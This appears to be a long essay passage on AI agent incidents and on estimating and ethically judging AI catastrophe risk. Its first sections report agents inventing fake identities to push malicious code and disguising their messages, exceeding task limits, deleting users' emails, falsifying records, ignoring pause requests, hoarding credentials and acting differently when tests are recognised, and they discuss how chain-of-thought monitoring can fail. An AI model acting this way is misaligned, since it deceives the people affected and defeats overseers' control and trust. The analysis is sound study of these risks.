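In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent had also mistaken two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of this, and it ended all the runs within an hour of the security alert.

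The task was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without exceeding the task's limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told. A human tester would not have needed to be told either, so it is hard to blame the fake identities on unclear instructions.

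AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent's persistence at its task. AISI could not establish when the agent thought it was dealing with real people, and its evidence on this is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its behavior looks more like Mythos 5's in Anthropic's tests than like deliberate fraud.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models are. A developer might well profit from that impression, but AISI sells no models, and GitHub, where the agent posted its code, confirmed that the activity broke its rules.

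### How often agents overstep

Anthropic found about one breach for every 23,500 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. Neither figure is a general rate of misbehaviour, because an agent has little reason to break the rules when its task is easy and little opportunity when it has no way out of the test. AISI, by contrast, gave its agents hard tasks and an open internet connection.

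Milder cheating is common on long tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, reports it in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more. About 25 of the 44 misalignment incidents METR analysed involved deception. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled a user who looked closely.

AISI sees no clear sign of anything like its own case outside tests. But AI systems do breach instructions in smaller ways in ordinary use. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports on a study that collected examples from systems made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. One agent deleted and archived large numbers of emails without the user's consent. Another, told not to alter some computer code, started a second process that altered it. A collection of bad cases can't show how common they are across all AI use.

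### Evidence that control is improving

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model breaks into the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Because OpenAI already had these measures, the result supports the view that ordinary precautions can control today's agents.

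A 100-fold fall in the share of agents that break in may still not be enough when there are very many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise break in, a 100-fold fall reduces the number from 1,000 to 10. A single agent set up the main message board in July, and a single agent found the login details that the others used against Hugging Face.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it learned from the incident, so they should do well on that incident. A more informative test will be whether they catch behaviour that nobody has thought of yet.

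A few agents read the message board, decided that the attack was wrong and left. OpenAI reports that others took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Most people would prefer this to helping with the theft, but nobody had authorised either, so a developer who wants predictable agents has reason to worry about both.

The developers have also had successes with training. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI systems acting as researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This is encouraging, especially if AI can do such work faster than people, but reducing a known failure is easier than finding one that nobody has noticed. Anthropic also gives Claude Opus 5.5 a "low" rating for misalignment, though it is assessing a model it sells.

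OpenAI is trying to remove one cause of the July attack. It now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and either asking about it or stopping safely. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

All this evidence would be weaker if models behaved differently whenever they recognised a test, as Christiano says they already do. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no serious misbehaviour. By a standard rule of thumb, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well only for that reason, only the other 100 were informative, and the upper limit rises to 3%. If it recognised every test, the developer would learn nothing from the results about how it will behave elsewhere.

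In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 did real harm because it mistook the real world for a simulation. People usually worry about the opposite problem, that a model will behave well in tests and badly outside them. A model that will attack simulated companies but not real ones is safe only as long as it can reliably tell them apart.

Developers could train a model to treat every target as real. Such a model would be safer, but it might also refuse to attack simulated targets, so nobody could measure how dangerous its skills were. Clearer rules about what is in scope would avoid some of this difficulty, and Anthropic thinks they would probably have prevented its own incidents. Such rules would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents knew they were out of scope.

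For now, people can learn a lot from what models write while they reason. The agents that falsified records of their actions discussed cheating quite openly in their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why. One possible reason is that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on this reasoning, so the models have had little practice at making it look good. People could lose this advantage if developers began to reward models for reasoning that looks innocent, or if more capable models worked out that people rely on reading it.

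### What this shows about far more capable machines

In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gives her personal view that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get.

There is a good argument that the trend will carry over to stronger machines. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes AI systems that fail at something people want from those that succeed at something people don't want. As systems become more capable, they should fail less often but get better at doing unwanted things. The July attack was mostly of the second kind. METR thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Future systems may be both cleverer and more numerous. OpenAI also found agents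 that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access and login details because these might be useful to the group, much as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

The defences that worked in July may not work against such systems. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone's vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have convinced the maintainer.

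However, Christiano himself grants that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were not attempting a full takeover, and Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere or to escape deliberately. When Hugging Face locked out the agents that were still running, one of them guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. The OpenAI agents also interfered with one another, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. All three organisations had switched off safeguards that ordinary users' models have. Proponents of the normal-technology view can reasonably say that people left dangerous tools running without enough supervision and know how to do better.

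The agents' clumsiness is not much comfort in the long run, because it will probably disappear as models improve. Their narrow aims are a better reason for hope, but it is also worrying that they gained deep access to two companies' systems while trying only to pass a test.

Greater ability could also help. A cleverer agent might have realised that its task was broken and said so, which would have been best for everyone. Whether it reported the problem would depend on what its training had rewarded. Developers are changing that training as models become more capable, so it is risky to extrapolate the trend in either direction.

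The incidents are therefore strong evidence that current training can produce agents that knowingly break rules, and that companies can fail to notice for weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to stop people from correcting it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to answer such questions after serious incidents and to check whether the developer's remedies address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need much deeper access than METR had in its six days at OpenAI.

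## How likely catastrophe is, and how to reason when nobody knows

No superintelligence exists to learn from, so every estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe is somebody's judgment. Published estimates range from well under 1% to 80%, partly because people were answering different questions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The question set no deadline, and it included outcomes in which people survive but permanently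 lose control.

AI Impacts asked researchers about extinction or something like it in four ways. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the other. The 10% version was only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than the broader category that includes them. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but researchers evidently don't have a precise number in mind. Their forecasts of timing were just as inconsistent. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but didn't give full automation of every occupation the same chance until 2116.

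AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time the median answer on extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. That question had 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high figures. If five researchers say 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 54%, the median is 10% and the mean is 18%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is better for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right.

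Because so few researchers replied, those who worry about the risk may be over-represented. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano supposed that worried researchers are three times as likely to reply. If 60 of 200 worried researchers reply and 90 of 900 others do, the worried make up 40% of the replies but only 18% of the researchers. A correction of that size would matter, but it would still leave a large minority who take the risk seriously. Even if everyone who didn't reply to the 2024 survey thinks the risk is zero, about 5% of the researchers contacted put it at 10% or more.

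Many AI researchers are both optimistic and worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may well favour building the technology.

Campaigners and journalists tend to state the results more starkly than the surveys justify. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told the broadcaster TVW that the median view among researchers is roughly a "10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The figure matches the 2024 survey, but the survey question also covered outcomes other than everyone dying, and it did not include the condition "if we keep building it".

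Smaller surveys show similar disagreement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and still others said people know far too little to estimate it, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

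*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a survey that asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models' answers probably repeat published expert surveys in their training data, so they add almost no independent evidence.

### A Delphi study and the forecasting tournaments

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

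The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest average estimate, at 21.5%. The experts estimated that sensible, affordable precautions would lower that to 12% and lower the figure for misaligned AI by 8 points to 9%, but would not bring any risk below 5%.

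These figures look much worse than the AI Impacts ones, but this study counted far milder outcomes as "catastrophic". An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and COVID-19 killed several million people. Humanity could recover from most outcomes that would qualify, so the study provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

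The 18 risks overlap, and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe. There is therefore no single 10% figure for AI as a whole, though readers of NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* might suppose there is. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if 18 risks of 10% each were independent, but 10% if all 18 catastrophes happened in exactly the same circumstances.

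Saeri and colleagues report that they could track replies from only two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. Another channel let people nominate themselves. Experts rated only risks in their own specialities, which may be the ones that worry them most.

Forecasters with good track records usually give lower numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The median estimate for human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3% among the experts, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than 800 million people by 2030, Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35%.

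A good record on elections and wars may not carry over to AI. In the same tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Superforecasters have since predicted faster progress than experts on at least one question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, against 2030 for experts. Forecasts of extinction from AI depend partly on forecasts of how fast AI will improve, so people who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate the risk of extinction.

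Discussion alone does not seem to produce agreement. The Institute later had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend weeks reading and debating the same material. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

### Estimates from people inside the companies

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite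 safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a time limit, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The dated figures are easier to compare as yearly rates. If the risk is spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Williams's yearly rate is more than 30 times Hubinger's, though it is for a case in which nobody intervenes.

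These people know more than outsiders about what is coming, but reporters notice the ones who are willing to give a probability of catastrophe. Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk, interviewed Nanda and Irving on film. It found people through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, divides an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Showing these steps makes his overall estimate easier to dispute. The second column of figures below treats the arrival of the machines as certain, and the last two columns are invented to show how a sceptic and a pessimist might differ.

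| Step | Carlsmith | Machines certain | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI agents that plan strategically | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 50% | 90% |
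| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **10%** | **0.5%** | **55%** |

Carlsmith multiplies six probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, to get about 5%. Treating the first two steps as certain roughly doubles the result, even if the other four probabilities stay the same. The sceptic and the pessimist agree about what people will build, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred because they disagree about alignment and about whether people could contain a failure.

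Carlsmith gave the 5% estimate in a 2021 draft. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He later argued that people should not wait for predictable news before changing their minds. Someone who says 5% today but is sure she will say 10% after talking to a much smarter AI system should say 10% now.

Yudkowsky objects that splitting a prediction into many steps tends to make the final probability too low. His best-known example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, which comes to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. One reason is that people dislike giving any step a probability near 100%. If ten steps are each 99% likely, someone who cautiously says 90% for each will get 35% overall instead of 90%.

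People also forget how much they can learn about one step from passing the one before. Suppose two safeguards both work if alignment is easy and both fail if it is hard, and each possibility is 50% likely. Each safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is also 50%, not the 25% you would get by multiplying. Carlsmith estimated each step given the earlier ones for this reason, but it is hard to imagine such conditions fully. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same disaster, such as the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

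The opposite bias is just as easy to produce. Someone could list six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that catastrophe is 74% likely. Both lists are honest, so it is sensible to do the calculation both ways and be suspicious if the answers differ greatly.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a similar diagram but left out the probabilities, because they thought many were too uncertain to fill in without much more research. Their diagram is a fault tree, which engineers use to work out how a nuclear power station could fail. It has six conditions, all of which must hold before a self-improving AI causes a catastrophe. Two of them are that people fail to contain the AI and that nobody deters it from acting on its unsafe goals. The diagram is useful even without probabilities,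 because preventing any one condition prevents a catastrophe by that route, however likely the others are.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a company produces an argument that its new system has only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that this is the risk only if the argument is sound. The total risk also includes the chance that it is flawed:

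total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

If there is a 10% chance of a flaw in the company's argument, and the risk is 20% when there is one, the total risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the company's figure of 0.1%. Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would still be about 2% if the company used the same argument to claim a risk of one in a million.

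A second argument would help much more if it relied on different evidence. If each argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, independently of the other, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed, and the total risk falls to about 0.3%. But two arguments that both rely on a model's behaviour in tests may fail together, because a model that can tell when it is being tested would undermine both.

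The weak point of this method is that no one knows the risk if the argument is flawed. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. If the 20% in the example were 1%, the total would be 0.19%. The method also applies to arguments for doom. If someone's argument implies a 95% risk, but they see a 30% chance that it is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, their overall estimate should be 68%.

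### Checking whether a bomb could burn the atmosphere

Physicists first calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air in the summer of 1942, three years before they had a bomb. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley led by Robert Oppenheimer. He suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse. Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel across the country to consult Arthur Compton, who was in charge of part of the project. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe looked for errors in Teller's assumptions and found some.

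Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that they had agreed to stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere came out above about three in a million. Bethe remembered no such gamble and said that ignition was impossible. The main reason is that hot air loses energy as radiation faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set this out in a 1946 report, but they recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

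They were right about the atmosphere, but careful physicists at the same laboratory later made a serious mistake about the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954. They expected it to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The arithmetic was fine but an assumption was wrong, which is the sort of flaw Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had in mind.

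According to Compton, the physicists identified the possible disaster, looked for a mechanism, had a sceptic check the calculation, and set a limit on acceptable risk before they knew the answer. The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a similar figure, which he calls the Compton constant, for loss of control. The companies could copy the procedure, but they have no well-tested physics to rely on, so their figure would resemble Carlsmith's estimate much more than Bethe's calculation. The physicists were not ideal judges either, because they were checking their own project, in secret and during a war.

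### Rules for choosing without reliable odds

Suppose that life without superintelligence is worth 100 to everyone, life with an aligned superintelligence is worth 120, and extinction is worth 0. People must either build it now or wait. Under an expected-value rule, they multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the option with the higher total. Under a worst-case rule, they choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under a regret rule, they compare the most they could lose by choosing wrongly, which is 100 if they build and 20 if they wait. Under a precautionary rule, they wait until the builder shows that the risk is acceptably low.

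| Rule | Risk of 10% | Risk of 18% | Risk of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Build (108 against 100) | Wait (98 against 100) | Build |
| Worst case | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Least regret | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Precaution | Wait | Wait | Build, if the builder can show it |

The 10% and 18% are the median and mean of the same AI Impacts survey, so the result of an expected-value rule can flip depending on which average is used. The result also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If someone values extinction at −10,000 because it would prevent all future generations, the highest acceptable risk falls from 17% to 0.2%. Jones's growth model, described earlier, is a more detailed calculation of this kind and is just as sensitive to its inputs.

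The worst-case rule avoids these problems by ignoring probabilities, but that is also its flaw. It would forbid a cancer drug if anyone could imagine the drug ending the world. It also doesn't help us choose when waiting could end in extinction too, for instance through an engineered plague that an aligned superintelligence would have stopped.

Expected value can also give implausible answers when probabilities are tiny and the stakes have no upper limit. In Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt, so if you follow expected value, your decisions will be controlled by whoever claims the largest stakes. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future people would count for more than saving 900 people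 today for certain.

One answer is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but people can then split a large risk into pieces that each fall below it. If the limit is one in a million, a company could release a thousand systems that each carry a risk of one in two million, for a combined risk of about one in 2,000, so the limit has to apply to the whole programme. Another answer comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006), who adapted it from John Rawls. He would use the worst-case rule only when people lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the extra gain, and face an unacceptable outcome that is realistic and not merely imaginable. The third condition excludes the mugger. Whether the rule covers superintelligence depends mostly on the second, because someone who is dying of cancer may care a great deal about the gain.

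The objection about tiny probabilities has little force against a person who says 10%. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that no industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's figure is about 100 times that limit for each person, without counting the loss of humanity's future. The objection is stronger against someone who asks for a donation by claiming it will lower the risk by a billionth.

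### Saying 10% and carrying on

A laboratory director can believe that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and go on building it without contradicting herself. The 10% is the total risk, and to judge her own conduct she also needs to know what the risk would be if she stopped. If it would rise to 11%, because less careful rivals would take the lead, then by her own beliefs she is making people safer. If it would fall to 9%, she is adding a percentage point of risk, which in expectation is more than 80 million deaths.

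Nanda gives the right kind of reason for working at Google DeepMind when he says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Irving doubts that the companies have as good an excuse. According to SMARTmania, he thinks they exaggerate how much they are stuck in a coordination problem and that they could stop on their own.

The director's reason is a safety argument, so she has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose she is 70% confident that her laboratory lowers the risk by one percentage point, but thinks that if she is mistaken, it raises the risk by three points by speeding up the race. The expected effect is −0.7 + 0.9, an increase of 0.2 points. She might therefore have to conclude that she should stop, even though she is fairly sure she is helping. Her salary and reputation also depend on her reaching the opposite conclusion. Mary Phuong of Google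 DeepMind similarly invites people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

If five laboratories each say they must stay ahead because the others are less careful, at least one of them is wrong. A company that continues only because its rivals do should welcome an enforceable agreement for all of them to stop. If it opposes every such agreement, it needs a different reason to continue, perhaps Bostrom's argument that a pause could backfire.

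To meet her logical responsibility, someone who says 10% and carries on should therefore state what outcome the figure covers, by when, and on what assumptions. She should also estimate the risk if she stopped, with evidence that people outside her company can check. Like Compton, she should name in advance the figure at which she would stop. Otherwise she could say 10% this year and 20% the next without having to change what she does.

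## Who may expose everyone to such a risk

A laboratory director can act consistently with her beliefs and still wrong the people she endangers, because she never asked for their consent. Suppose her company's next system has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 82 million expected deaths, about as many as the Second World War caused. This is an average, because the system would kill either everyone or no one.

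Edge's *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* imagines ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to switch on a superhuman machine. The piece treats it as almost self-evident that no single company should decide the fate of humanity, but describes never building such a machine as a prospect nearly as scary as building one. Most people would probably agree that the ten men should not decide, but it is harder to say exactly why, and so what would fix the problem.

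### A right against risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right has exceptions. Others may put you at risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, you and your neighbours endanger each other by driving past each other's houses, but you all gain from having roads, so nobody has to ask permission before each journey.

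Superintelligence fits this exception badly. A rice farmer in Bangladesh imposes no comparable risk on the staff of an AI company, and nothing guarantees her a share of what they might gain.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations. One person can have several of these roles. For superintelligence, the result might look like this:

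| | Bears the risk | Benefits if it goes well | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | Yes | Yes, and they profit before then too | Yes |
| Patients in rich countries | Yes | Probably | Only as voters |
| Farmers in poor countries | Yes | Perhaps, much later | No |
| People not yet born | They might never exist | Yes, if they are born | No |

The heads of the companies would die with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to be careful. But they can also win fortunes and fame that the farmer cannot, so a gamble that looks attractive to them may be a bad one for her.

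If a right against risk covered even the tiniest risks, nobody could light a candle in a block of flats. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* accepts that rights seem to lose their force at very small probabilities, but says nobody has found a credible way to derive a cut-off, and that a cut-off which ignored the benefits of taking the risk would be implausible. An exemption for tiny risks doesn't help the director much, because 1% is a hundred times the Health and Safety Executive's yearly limit. She would have a much better defence if she could show that the risk was one in a billion, or about eight expected deaths.

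### Justifying the risk to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, called contractualism, we compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them together. The total of 82 million deaths therefore does not count in itself, and the director has to justify a 1% risk to each person separately.

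Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risky policy by people's prospects beforehand or by how their lives turn out. Suppose a city could add a chemical to its water that would prevent headaches for a million residents but kill one of them at random. If we judge by prospects, each resident faces a one-in-a-million risk of death, which many would accept to be free of headaches. But if we judge by outcomes, the city must not add the chemical, because someone would die so that others could avoid headaches, and no headache is as bad as death. Judging by outcomes takes the victim more seriously, but it would also seem to forbid delivery vans, since they are bound to kill someone eventually.

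Judging the risk by each person's prospects is fairly favorable to the director. A 1% chance of dying now takes an average of about five months from someone with 40 years left to live. If the machine offers that person more than five months of extra life on average, it improves their prospects. But the director has to satisfy everyone, including those with the most to lose. In the earlier example of the 10-year-old and the sick 80-year-old, the highest acceptable risk would therefore be the child's limit of 30%. Someone who wants only a normal lifespan might object to any risk at all, though a dying patient could call that objection unreasonable.

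If the machine kills everyone, a healthy child loses nearly a whole life, and nobody survives to benefit. But a child with a fatal disease loses just as much if nobody builds the machine. The two complaints are equally strong, so a contractualist who judges by outcomes needs some other way to choose, such as distinguishing killing people from failing to save them.

### People who might live later

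In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He suspects that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated that if the Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. A 1% chance of losing them amounts to an expected loss of 100 trillion lives, over a million times the 82 million expected deaths among people alive today.

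Others deny that these missing lives are a loss to anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson thinks we should make people happy but have no obligation to create more happy people. Someone who is never born has no complaint, because that person never exists. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that causing extinction is wrong because it harms people already alive, who die early or suffer from knowing what is coming.

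Parfit raised a problem for views like Narveson's. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons people 300 years later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so its victims would never have existed without it. If an act can be wrong only by making some particular person worse off, the government did not wrong them, which is hard to believe. However, the waste harms people who actually exist, so someone can condemn the policy and also hold that a planet without people has no victims.

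People alive today also have their own reasons to want humanity to continue. Samuel Scheffler points out in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many of our projects depend on there being people after us. A cancer researcher would see much less point in her work if she knew humanity would end a month after her death.

A 1% risk of killing everyone needs a very good justification almost regardless of this dispute, since it amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The dispute matters much more for how long people should wait for a safer machine, because Bostrom's case for very long delays depends on counting future lives.

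### Jonas and the duty to keep humanity going

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, tried to explain without counting lives why causing human extinction is forbidden. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argues that people must act in ways that allow genuine human life to continue. Older moral rules dealt mostly with neighbours and the near future because people could do little damage beyond that, but modern technology has removed this limit.

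Jonas thinks people may gamble with their own lives, and sometimes with the interests of others, but never with the existence of humanity. When so much is at stake, he gives a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of bliss. He allows leaders to take huge risks to prevent a supreme evil, but not to gain a supreme good, because people can live without one. By this standard, the hope of ending ageing would not justify risking extinction, but building a machine might be justified if it were the only way to stop a plague from killing everyone.

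Narveson's reply doesn't refute Jonas, who agrees that people who don't exist have no rights. Jonas compares the duty to a parent's responsibility for a newborn baby, who has done nothing to earn care and can offer nothing in return. The comparison is imperfect because the baby already exists. Jonas therefore has to claim that the existence of beings who can take responsibility is good in itself, and he supports this with a theory of purpose in nature that many philosophers reject. Most people don't need the theory because they already want humanity to continue, and it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't want that.

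Religious believers can ground such a duty differently. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the treatment of workers in industrial economies. Leo XIII held that a worker who accepts harsh terms only because he fears something worse is a victim of injustice, even though he agreed to them. By the same reasoning, a country that accepted the risk of superintelligence only because a rival would otherwise build it would not have consented freely.

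In Catholic teaching, human life is a gift from God, and Pope Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* (2015) that the world also belongs to those who come after us. A Catholic therefore has a reason to protect humanity's future that doesn't depend on the number of possible lives. But the duty to protect people also covers the sick, so it doesn't settle how much risk is too much.

### Objections to requiring consent

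Every technology endangers people who never agreed to it. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, roughly one in 7,000 of the world's population, and many of the victims are pedestrians. If consent were always necessary, nobody could run a bus. The right not to be put at risk therefore can't be absolute, but Hansson's version isn't, since it allows for roads. A 1% risk is also about 70 times the average person's yearly risk from traffic, and people can lower the speed limit after a road crash, whereas nobody would be left to make changes after a disaster that killed everyone.

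Unanimous consent is impossible. If one person in a million refused, 8,200 people would veto the machine. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young children can't consent to such a risk. People who want the machine could also demand the same veto over a ban. Since the test can't be literal consent from everyone, the practical question is what could come close enough.

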